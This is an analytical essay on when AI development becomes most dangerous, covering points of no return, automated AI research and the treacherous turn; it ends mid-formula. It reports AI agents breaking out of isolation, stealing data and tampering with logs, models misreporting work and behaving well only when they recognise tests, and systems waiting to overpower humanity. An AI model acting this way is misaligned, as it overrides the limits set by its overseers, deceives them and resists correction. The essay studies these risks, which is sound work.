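# Which future moment in AI development is most worth worrying about

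## What makes one moment in AI development the most dangerous

Researchers who think that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe disagree about when the danger will be greatest. Some point to the stage at which AI systems take over AI research. Others point to the first system that could overpower humanity, or the first that gives a handful of people the means to kill or rule millions. Still others expect dependence on AI to build up slowly, with no single most dangerous moment, and some think it is a mistake to look for a future moment at all. The dispute matters in practice because anyone who writes a safety rule has to decide when it takes effect, and people and money assigned to one stage are not available for another.

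Most of the disasters in this debate are irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction from two outcomes that leave people alive: a collapse from which civilization cannot recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses any meaningful say in its own future but may stay prosperous. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues ends its developers did not intend. This is usually a minor problem if people can quickly switch the system off. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, stop or direct the AI systems that matter. Misalignment can lead to loss of control, but so can dependence on systems that work as intended.

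### Three dates for one disaster

When does an AI disaster take place? One could give the date when the harm happens, the date when nobody can prevent it any longer, or the date when action would do the most good. The debate often runs these together. They can lie years apart, as in this invented timeline:

| Date | What happens | Chance that a determined effort begun then prevents the disaster |
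|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | A company plans to hand most of its research to AI. No system can do the work yet. | 20% |
| Early 2028 | The company trains such a system. It is misaligned, and the company's tests miss this. It runs only on the company's own servers. | 50% |
| Late 2028 | The system designs its successor. Competitors copy the approach. | 15% |
| Mid-2029 | Armies, banks and power companies in forty countries rely on the successor. | 1% |
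| 2032 | The successor seizes power grids and weapons. Millions die. | 0% |

The harm comes in 2032. The point of no return, the date after which the people concerned can do little to prevent a given disaster, falls around mid-2029. The best time to act was early 2028, when one company could have switched off one system, but nothing would have looked wrong.

Acting even earlier, in 2027, would mean pressing for safeguards that are partly guesses, because there would be no system to examine yet. As people wait, they learn more but lose leverage, so the best date to act depends on which happens faster. Different made-up percentages could make 2027 the best date.

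Some disasters have no obvious date of harm, so someone who waits for that date before worrying could wait forever. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people could be permanently disempowered without an acute disaster. They hand consequential decisions to AI systems, gradually lose their own ability to decide, and eventually have no realistic way to take the decisions back. Delegation alone does not amount to this, because people may keep both the right to decide and the option of replacing the system.

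### The point of no return

AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued for watching the point of no return in his 2020 essay *The date of AI Takeover*. People who plan their careers around AI risk tend to count the years until AI systems openly hold political power. Kokotajlo thought they should count the years until they can no longer reduce the risk much, because work that takes effect after that point comes too late. That point might arrive years before anything that looks like a takeover.

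His most dramatic example is a superhuman AI agent that still runs only on its developer's computers. Nobody knows how to align it. Rival developers will soon have their own version, and they will release it because there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The only defense against it would be another misaligned system. At that point the outcome is already settled, though the conquest itself may take years.

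A less dramatic example involves only weak, narrow AI systems spread through the economy. Their abilities grow faster than the methods for keeping them safe, and they earn so much money that nobody can overcome the political opposition to slowing down. To prevent this, safety research or a political movement would have had to start earlier. In another example, AI is good at hardly anything except persuasion. Public debate becomes so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously, or the people who were already worried about AI lose their ability to think clearly.

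The persuasion case should bother anybody who tracks AI abilities to know when to start worrying, because in that case the capacity to respond is lost before the impressive abilities appear, if they appear at all. This is only a possibility, and Kokotajlo attached no probabilities to any of the three cases.

Kokotajlo also quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who was discussing existential risks in general and used climate change as an example of damage that comes long after its cause. Ord advised focusing on "the time of action", when people can still do something, rather than the time when the event occurs. Kokotajlo treats this as basically his own point. The two ideas are close, but the time of action is the whole period before the deadline set by a point of no return. The best moment to act may come well before that deadline, as early 2028 does in the timeline above.

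Such a deadline could pass without warning, because the world economy might not speed up first, as many people assumed it would. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argued that faster growth and the loss of influence would both be effects of AI progress, but possibly of different abilities and after different delays. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheap enough to replace a great many workers, and firms have to build products and factories around it. A single very clever system that costs a million dollars a day could be the power behind a political faction long before that. It might need to do even less. If it persuades the authorities that its safety training worked, the few people calling for more safeguards lose the argument, and any further delay helps the system.

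Kokotajlo's historical parallel is colonial conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, and in his reading there was little non-Western peoples could do by then to change course. Yet world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy, and he grants that the point of no return could also come years after growth accelerates. The argument therefore means that accelerating growth can't be relied on as a warning, but it gives no reason to think the point of no return must come early.

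The same essay uses the term "crucial period" for the time leading up to the first potential point of no return. Kokotajlo thinks the length of this period matters less than the conditions during it: how many developers are near the front, how alarmed people are, and whether there are warning shots, which are limited AI failures visible enough to prompt action before a larger one.

### No return for whom?

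A commenter on the 2020 essay objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a class of interventions. For example, when a dropped 1 kg ball becomes impossible to stop depends on what you have to stop it with. After t seconds of free fall, its momentum is 9.8t kg·m/s. A net that tears above 19.6 kg·m/s can stop the ball during the first two seconds, and a net twice as strong can stop it during the first four.

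In the invented timeline, the point of no return also depends on who is trying to act and what they are willing to do. For a lone safety researcher at the company, it may come in early 2028, on the day her managers overrule her. A government willing to cut the power to data centres has until 2029, and one willing to accept a national blackout might have longer.

The commenter also objected that influence is lost continuously. Some was lost when OpenAI launched, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on the problem. The commenter thought it would be surprising if that history contained one identifiable moment when everything went wrong. Kokotajlo had acknowledged in the essay, though only in a closing aside, that control might slip away over several years. He replied that he had tied the point of no return to a particular "we" and the influence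 this "we" has now, so it comes when the little influence they have left is mostly gone.

That saves the idea, but the date now depends on who is asking and on what they are able and willing to do. Anyone who calls some stage of AI development *the* point of no return still has to specify which disaster, which people and which means they have in mind.

A point of no return is hardest to pin down when it depends on people's willingness to act. *AI timelines and points of no return* discusses one definition of a "soft" point of no return, when people could in theory still turn AI systems off but there is not enough geopolitical will left to do it. It is odd to call this a point of no return, because political will can come back. Voters who are indifferent this year may be furious after a wave of layoffs. The definition could still hold if governments became so captive to AI interests that nobody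 independent was left to change course. But that capture would have to be shown, and a lack of support for regulation in any given year does not show it.

### Why the likeliest disaster may not deserve the most worry

Suppose that stage A of AI development carries a 10% chance of disaster, and that acting now would avert a tenth of that risk. Stage B carries a 4% chance, and acting now would avert half of it. Multiply the two numbers for each stage:

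- A: 10% × 1/10 = 1 percentage point of risk averted
- B: 4% × 1/2 = 2 percentage points of risk averted

The likelihood of disaster alone does not determine which moment deserves the most worry, at least if worry is meant to guide action. Someone with a year to spend should work on moment B, even though moment A is two and a half times as likely to end in disaster.

The result depends heavily on the share of the risk that action can avert, which is also the harder number to estimate. If acting now could avert a fifth of the risk at A, the two stages would tie. The comparison should also account for severity. If a disaster at B would kill a million people and one at A would kill everyone, A scores far higher. And because stages come in sequence, work on an early one can also reduce the risk at a later one. If B comes first and the measures that make it safer would also remove a quarter of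 the risk at A, B scores 2 points plus a quarter of 10, or 4.5. So someone whose worst fear is a takeover by a superhuman system could sensibly put all her effort into an earlier stage.

These percentages are invented, and nobody has reliable ones. The calculation is still useful, because two people who worry most about different moments may agree on how dangerous each stage is and disagree only about what anyone can still do about the danger.

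### The criteria and the competing answers

Most answers depend on some mix of what AI systems can do, how widely people use them, and whether people can still correct them.

The danger an AI system poses depends on both its ability and its use. Ability can be tested, so it is the natural basis for a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a developer or government intends to add safeguards or stop. But a mediocre system that controls power stations could do far more harm than a very able one that isn't connected to anything. Use also includes internal deployment, a developer's use of an AI system for its own work, which the public may not see, whether or not the developer ever releases the system.

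Sienicki and Sienicki offer a formula for the ability to correct, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI is the consequential abilities of AI systems at time t and C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt what those systems do. When ability grows faster than control, the gap G widens. As they admit, neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate G. A widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, because the safeguards may have margin to spare, and a steady gap may already be unsafe. The formula is shorthand, but it shows why a list of AI abilities cannot show when the danger will arise without some account of the people and institutions responsible for control.

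The main candidates for the most dangerous moment are these:

- The automation of AI research, which could set off recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems, which in turn build better ones) and so an intelligence explosion, years of AI progress compressed into months or less.
- The first system able to overpower humanity, often imagined as a superintelligence, AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all intellectual tasks.
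- The point at which a few people gain the means to kill or rule many, whether through uplift (how much better people do at a task with AI help than with the tools they already had) or through sole command of the strongest systems.
- No single point, because the danger is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government.
- No special future moment at all. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for general resilience, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

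People can agree on which moment is most dangerous and still fear opposite outcomes. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts experts by the outcome they expect. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever builds sufficiently advanced AI first can overpower everybody else. Under the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of superintelligence and probably dies out. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work but leaves states and economies recognisable. Believers in the first two doctrines largely agree about the pace of progress, and both tend to expect automated research to speed it up dramatically, but they disagree about whether the operators will keep control of what they build. Believers in dominance therefore have a reason to build advanced AI first, which is what believers in extinction dread.

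Some of this has already begun. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, now do a fair amount of the work in AI laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, on their own, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. Agents do worse where success is a matter of judgment. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Control of agents is also imperfect. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, and OpenAI reports that its safety work grew faster afterward. Full automation of AI research is still ahead, and on this evidence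 so is a system that could overpower humanity. Figures on research tasks are much weaker evidence of how close a malicious user is to mass killing, or of how far dependence has already gone.

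## When AI systems take over AI research

Staff at the leading AI companies who worry about catastrophe often point to the stage when AI systems take over building AI. They fear that progress would speed up just as people stopped understanding where it came from.

### An old argument with a lower bar

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the basic argument in 1965. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" (quoted in Lermen, 2026, *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*), and those machines could design better ones still.

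This reasoning doesn't establish how fast the process would go. Suppose the first machine takes a year to design its successor. If each generation takes twice as long as the one before, the fourth successor arrives after 15 years. If each takes half as long, it arrives before the end of the second year. Good's premises fit both sequences, but only the faster one deserves the name "explosion".

The modern version of the argument requires only an AI system that matches good researchers at AI research, because a company could run a huge number of copies. The system might be useless at other tasks, such as diplomacy or plumbing. It could arrive years before anything Good would have called ultraintelligent, and its work might produce the ultraintelligent machine. People who give this answer therefore want the world to pay attention earlier than people who fear superintelligence itself do.

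### What people inside the companies expect

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told the *Guardian* in December 2025 that people will have to decide some time between 2027 and 2030 whether to let AI systems train their own successors.

Five months later, in *Import AI 455* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He meant a system that could plausibly build its successor by itself. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he put the chance for 2027 at 30% and based his case mainly on benchmark trends. Clark said he held this view reluctantly. He was forecasting something different from Kaplan's decision, because a company could have such a system and choose not to let it build a successor.

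By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. If he is right, the dangerous stage has already begun.

Kaplan, Clark and Amodei see systems and internal figures that outsiders do not, but they also run a company whose value rises when investors believe its products are about to become extraordinarily powerful. The worry extends well beyond people with a financial stake, though. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from industry and academia, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks.

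Some confident doubts about AI's abilities have also held up poorly. Around the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI training company Mechanize, argued in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that models were very far from doing even fairly simple software engineering on their own. By May 2026, AI was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved. This doesn't refute Erdil's larger claim that automating research would be vastly harder than automating simple programming.

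### How automation could make other dangers worse

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give the fullest statement of the case in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published on 28 September. They argue that governments should prepare urgently for an intelligence explosion. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, as well as Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, they wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper does not commit their employers to anything.

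Chan and colleagues expect companies to automate AI research before most other kinds of work, because the research happens almost entirely on computers and its success is often easy to measure. The companies also know their own working methods better than anybody else's, and the first to automate gains a large advantage over competitors. Current systems still cheat on tasks, disobey instructions and misrepresent what they have done. GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers at OpenAI can solve in hours or days. Even so, Chan and colleagues take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years.

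Their argument begins with copying. A company that wants another top human researcher has to find one, but it can run another copy of an AI system as soon as it has the computing power. Chan and colleagues estimate how many copies that might mean by counting tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI alone can generate roughly 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the authors treat as one researcher's working day:

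10¹³ tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

That is 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten either way. Frontier companies now employ thousands of people. The calculation assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's. It also uses OpenAI's entire capacity, so a company would have to stop serving customers to reach 20 million. A tenth of that capacity would still give 2 million.

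Twenty million researchers would not make progress thousands of times faster. Many would duplicate each other's work or wait for chips to run experiments, and training a large model can take three months or more regardless of how many researchers there are. Chan and colleagues find the evidence on these limits mixed, though on balance they think an explosion is possible.

As AI does more of the research, people see less of it, so they have fewer chances to catch mistakes and eventually lose the expertise to recognize them. Lermen tries to quantify the problem. If a company runs 10,000 AI agents that each produce 1,000 tokens a second, together they generate nearly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time would together average about 100 million words a day, enough to check roughly one ten-thousandth of that output.

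Oversight is less hopeless than that ratio suggests, because a research director can read summaries and check a sample instead of reading every line her staff write. But she has some reason to trust the people who write the summaries. In an automated laboratory, other AI systems would write them, and how to use AI to oversee AI reliably is still unsolved. Lermen adds that people who watch a competent automatic process tend to stop double-checking after the first few rounds. A misaligned system could then corrupt the training of its successor without anyone noticing, and the successor would do the next round of research.

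Lermen doubts that the automated researchers would solve this problem fast enough. Research that makes AI more capable usually produces a score, such as the share of programming problems a model gets right, and developers can train directly on that score. No comparable score exists for honesty or for willingness to accept correction. Evaluation awareness, a system's recognition that it is being tested, makes these traits even harder to measure, because a system may behave well only for the test. Chan and colleagues offer some encouraging evidence on the other side. AI systems have already found better solutions than human experts to an AI safety research problem, though this evidence covers only one problem.

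Faster research would also bring other threats sooner, and defences might not keep up. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject each person. In computer security, attack and defence are both mostly digital, so they could speed up together. But a hospital may still take weeks to install a fix that an AI system wrote in minutes.

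A small lead could also become a large one. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If it alone automates its research and speeds up tenfold, in the next three months it will make as much further progress as it would in 30 months at today's pace. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one in this way, and that a rival who sees this coming might attack first. They grant that the spread of technology could preserve the balance. It would have to spread quickly, because a secret that leaks after six months may by then describe an obsolete system.

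The paper therefore warns that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close". When that point of no return arrives depends on who is acting. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law would have little chance against a process that takes months, but a government that already had inspectors in the data centres and the legal power to stop the work might still have time. The paper recommends that governments build such powers in advance.

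The loss of oversight is the strongest part of the argument because it follows from handing over the research, even without an intelligence explosion. If automated research proceeded at roughly today's pace, people would have at least as much time to prepare defences as they do now, and a three-month lead would not turn into a much larger advantage. But they would still understand less and less of how their most powerful systems were developed.

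### A decision, a loop or a hidden system

People who worry about automated AI research may be thinking of quite different moments. Kaplan means the decision to let AI train its successor. Some mean the start of a self-sustaining loop, and others mean the period when a company uses a powerful system internally and nobody outside can see it.

A decision is a good moment to watch for because somebody can say no, but companies may never make this one all at once. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. That share could reach 50% and then 90% without anyone approving full automation, because each team hands over one more task when AI does it faster, and a team that refuses falls behind. Kaplan's moment of choice may therefore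 pass unnoticed unless some rule forces an explicit decision. For example, a company could require its board to sign off before any AI system runs the training of its successor.

Chan and colleagues define the loop in economic terms. They borrow a definition of self-sustaining acceleration in which AI systems are enough to keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Existing staff can still contribute under this definition, so the loop could start while a company still employed hundreds of researchers. Clark's system, by contrast, needs no people at all, but it might build a successor without starting the loop, because the one after that could be so much harder to build that progress slowed down. His 60% is therefore not a forecast of an intelligence explosion.

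Chan and colleagues think that AI has not yet made researchers productive enough to start the loop, though the newest systems are probably getting close. They also admit that the onset of an explosion is hard to define precisely. Telling a lasting acceleration from a couple of lucky discoveries could take months of data, and in a fast explosion those months would be the critical ones.

A hidden system could be dangerous before either of these things happens. Companies use their new models internally first, so a law that applies only when a model goes on sale doesn't cover the period when it may already be helping to design the next one. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, warned in its 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a misaligned system could gain a foothold in a company's own research before anyone outside knew it existed. Even if the system did exactly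 what its developers wanted, the company could accumulate enormous power with no outside check.

Most of the people Transformer interviewed in 2025 thought that companies' internal models were only about one release ahead of public ones. Companies need investors to believe that they have the best technology, which gives them a reason not to hide it. Erdil said that companies had not released something better because they didn't have it. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought and one of Chan's co-authors, thought that the incentive might change once internal systems did most of the research, because a company might then gain more by keeping its newest model from competitors than by selling access to it. Of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 of 25 expected companies or governments to reserve such systems increasingly for their own use.

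The public can fall far behind a company's internal AI even without deliberate secrecy. A company might spend three months on normal testing before it releases a model, and use the model for research in the meantime. If progress has sped up tenfold, the model will be out of date on release by the equivalent of two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

An AI system used only inside a company can still harm outsiders. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on an internal security evaluation. About 1,200 of them were supposed to work in isolation from one another, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, stole private information and tried to alter the records of their actions. These agents were not doing AI research, so the incident is little evidence of how close AI systems are to taking over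 that research. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these incidents are not known to have caused harm.

Of these three versions, the one about hidden systems has the best evidence, because it requires neither full automation nor accelerating progress, and its conditions partly hold today. It is also the furthest from a catastrophe. A company can use a powerful model in private for months with nothing worse than some embarrassing bugs, so anyone who predicts a disaster still has to explain what the model or its owners would do to cause it.

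### If AI already helps build AI, where is the line?

One objection to this answer is that the moment has no clear boundaries. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build AI, up from hardly any a few years ago. That change happened without any special moment, so it is unclear why the next few years should contain one.

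Chan and colleagues accept that such feedback loops are old. What may be new is how much of the work AI could take over, since each improvement in AI then speeds up a larger share of the process that produces the next improvement. Some simple arithmetic shows why the share matters. Imagine that AI does its part of the research in no time at all, that people do the rest at their usual speed, and that nothing else causes delay:

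| Share of the work AI does | Overall speed of research |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times as fast |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Going from 90% to 99% of research tasks automated would speed up research far more than going from 26% to 50%, even though it is a smaller step. Real gains would be well below what these percentages suggest, because experiments take time and AI does not work instantly. Still, automation could rise smoothly for years with modest results and then transform the pace of research as the last human tasks disappeared. The objection overlooks this possibility because it assumes that a gradual cause must have gradual effects.

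The table also shows why past experience is a poor guide. Modest effects so far don't rule out large ones later, and a rise from 1% to 26% doesn't mean an explosion is near, because the remaining 74% may include everything that is hard to automate.

Even if no natural line marks the point when AI takes over AI research, we can still measure how far the change has gone. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the share of research contributions that AI produces, the rate at which algorithms become more efficient, and how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also proposes indicators. This is a good reply to the objection, because an arbitrary line can work well enough, as the blood alcohol limit does in drink-driving laws.

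A threshold for the automation of AI research is useful only if someone can measure whether it has been crossed. A share of "research work" can mean a share of tasks, of hours or of importance, and the three can differ widely. An AI system that completes 95% of the tasks while people choose every research direction is different from one that completes half the tasks and chooses the directions itself. The people best placed to tell these cases apart work for the AI companies. Outsiders rely almost entirely on what the companies volunteer, which CSET calls patchy, and the early transparency laws do not focus on the automation of research. An AI company could therefore cross any threshold today, and outsiders would learn of it only when the company chose to publish the figure.

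## When a system first becomes able to overpower humanity

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think the decisive moment is the first time a misaligned AI system could win a conflict with humanity. They care less about who builds the system or how quickly. Until that moment, people who find that a system is dangerous can switch it off and work out what went wrong, but afterwards the system can stop them. The moment could pass unnoticed, because the system might wait for years before attacking, while people came to trust it more.

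### The treacherous turn

The best-known account of such a wait is the "treacherous turn" in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In Bostrom's account, a misaligned system behaves well while it is weak, and increasingly well as it gets smarter, because people would otherwise retrain it or shut it down. Once it is strong enough to get what it wants without human cooperation, it turns on people without warning.

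Bostrom imagined a world in which people draw the wrong lesson from AI's safety record. The first self-driving cars crash now and then, and smarter ones crash less. After years of this, people conclude that smarter AI is safer, with plenty of data to support them. Then a developer tests a far more capable system in a sealed environment, and it behaves impeccably. Both a well-meaning system and a misaligned one that understood its situation would behave this way.

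A system could also make this turn without having planned it. Suppose a developer trains a system to make the project's sponsor happy. While the system is weak, it can best please him by doing useful work. Once it can put electrodes in his brain, it does that instead, because they make him happier than any amount of useful work. A search for deception in the early years would have found nothing, because the system wasn't hiding anything.

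The planned version requires more of the system, which must have aims beyond its current task, some understanding that people can change it, and enough consistency to hold back through thousands of interactions. One of the main disagreements among researchers is whether ordinary training produces all of these.

### Only one attempt

In TIME in March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that getting anything right on the "first really critical try" is an extraordinary thing to ask of science or engineering. He and Soares developed the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they divide history into the time before an AI system could kill everyone and the time after. The argument has three premises:

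1. All testing happens before any system could win a conflict with humanity.
2. Conditions after that point differ from the tests in ways that no test can copy. In particular, the system really could win.
3. Nobody can correct a failure after that point, because the people who would correct it are dead or powerless.

If all three premises are true, the methods for keeping AI safe have to work the first time they are really needed, in conditions where nobody has tried them. To conclude that they will fail, Yudkowsky and Soares need the further claim that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's general introduction to the danger, lists this claim among its key points. A reader could accept the three premises and still think that today's training methods will turn out to be good enough.

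Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching spacecraft, which engineers test on the ground and can't reach after launch. A critical review, *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, points out that they dwell on the accidents and leave out all the spacecraft that came home safely. The complaint is fair, because people sometimes get difficult things right the first time. But rocket engineers know a lot about the vacuum and radiation their craft will meet, and can reproduce much of it on the ground. AI developers have no comparable theory of what their systems will do when they become much more capable.

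### What 300 clean tests would show

Suppose a developer runs 300 independent tests in which a system could do something terrible, and it never does. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

The developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. With 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound would fall to about 0.1%.

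The calculation assumes that later conditions resemble the tests, but under premise 2 they don't. A system that attacks only when it has at least a 90% chance of winning would pass all 300 tests, because its chance is zero while it runs on a few servers with engineers watching. It would also pass 3 million such tests. The developer's bound would then be close to zero, but would still give no evidence of what the system would do with a real opportunity.

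Even without premise 2, a 1% bound isn't very reassuring when a single failure is fatal. A system with a 1% chance of taking each real opportunity to seize control would have a 63% chance of taking at least one in 100.

A developer could try to fake an opportunity to win, for example by giving the system what look like the passwords to every server in the company. This test would be much more informative than an ordinary one, as long as the system believed the opportunity was real.

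### Systems that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness makes such tests less reliable. The best-known evidence comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025. The researchers trained OpenAI models to reason, before acting, about rules against covert misbehaviour, such as lying or secretly sabotaging a task. The training seemed to work very well. One model, o3, took covert actions in 13% of test cases before the training and 0.4% after it.

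But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. In one experimental training run, the share of cases in which this happened rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also found evidence that believing a situation was a test made models misbehave less. Some of the fall from 13% to 0.4% may therefore have come from models getting better at recognising tests.

How much does this weaken the 300 clean tests? Suppose the system always behaves well when it recognizes a test, so that only the others count:

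| Share of tests the system recognizes | Tests that count | Failure rate that 300 clean tests can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | above 1.0% |
| 20.6% | 238 | above 1.3% |
| 90% | 30 | above 9.5% |
| 100% | 0 | none |

At 20.6% the damage is small, and a developer could make up for it by running more tests. But that figure includes only cases where a model wrote down its suspicion. A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it, so the true share may be higher.

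The problem had grown by early 2026. That February, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety. According to the card, Apollo Research ran preliminary tests on early versions of the model and saw no flagrant misalignment. But the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

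None of this shows that a model is waiting for a chance to overpower humanity. Test scenarios are often contrived, so a model might recognize one just as a person would. Still, the models that most need testing are becoming the hardest to test, which gives premise 2 some support from real systems. That support isn't conclusive, because developers control everything a system sees during a test and may learn to build more convincing tests.

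A system doesn't need to recognize tests to make a treacherous turn. Even if it mistook every test for a real situation, it would still hold back if it could see that it would lose.

### Irving's coin flip

People outside MIRI also worry that the decisive evidence will come too late. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, now holds the same post at Resolution, a new nonprofit working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. In a TIME essay of 3 October, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He thinks what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. Several basic disputes about AI remain open, and he doesn't expect anyone to settle them before it is too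 late to change course. He wants to pause AI development now.

Irving put the risk at between 10% and 90% for years, felt unable to narrow it down, and eventually decided it was honest to give the middle, according to Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian-language account of his remarks. The 50% figure therefore mostly reflects his ignorance, and critics of such estimates have a point. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who disclaim any expertise in AI, urges readers to examine the pathways to catastrophe instead of seemingly precise probabilities. But Irving's case for a pause hardly depends on the 50%. At 10%, the bottom of his range, the expected toll would still be around 800 million deaths.

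It depends far more on the claim that the disputes won't be settled in time. Irving explains why in an interview with Tom Reed, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*. He expects a "phase shift" as models overtake the people who supervise them. Until then, people can usually tell whether a model's work is good and correct its mistakes. After that, models increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. All the evidence companies have comes from models that haven't reached that point.

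His example of how training can go wrong is Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind around 2022. The team had trained it to answer factual questions without saying anything racist, and it did this fairly well. When they then taught it to write poetry, the good behaviour didn't carry over to the new kind of task. It still answered factual questions politely, but it would readily write horrible racist poems.

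The developers noticed and could retrain the model, so Sparrow is also an example of how ordinary failures get fixed. Irving replies that after a serious alignment failure, there may be no one able to retrain the model. By contrast, if an experiment meant to make a model more capable produces a weak one, the company can try again.

Irving thinks the companies' alignment plans could work. He expects superintelligence in two or three years but allows that it might take 10 to 20. Resolution plans to use mathematics and scaled-down experiments to study problems that arise above human level. If it succeeds, some of the disputes could be settled in advance. A proof that one training method must fail, for instance, would save a company from learning this by trying it. Irving's prediction that the answers will come too late therefore depends partly on how much time he expects people to give this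 research.

Some people at the AI companies are not much more confident. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work and recently joined its board, expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence unless alignment becomes more robust, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

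### What would it take to win?

A system might not need to outdo people at everything to overpower humanity. According to a summary of Irving's TIME essay in the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026), he thinks four kinds of skill would be enough: hacking, to take over computers and move between them; persuasion, to get people to act on its behalf; hiding its thoughts; and planning and coordination among many agents. He considers these very close to abilities that companies train for on purpose. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes a similar point in a passage quoted by CBS News, saying that AI only has to surpass "enough" human abilities to become very dangerous.

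The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that intelligence isn't a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals to people to superintelligence. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his argument only requires this trend to continue past the human level. His reply answers the complaint about the word "intelligence", but doesn't show how much a very intelligent system could do with limited knowledge and access.

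Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to work this out. A brilliant system that lacks the relevant facts still has to run experiments, and one that can't act on the world has almost no effect on it. Luuk simulates agents that search for working ideas among many duds. An agent's chance of picking a productive idea is

π = β + (1 − β)r

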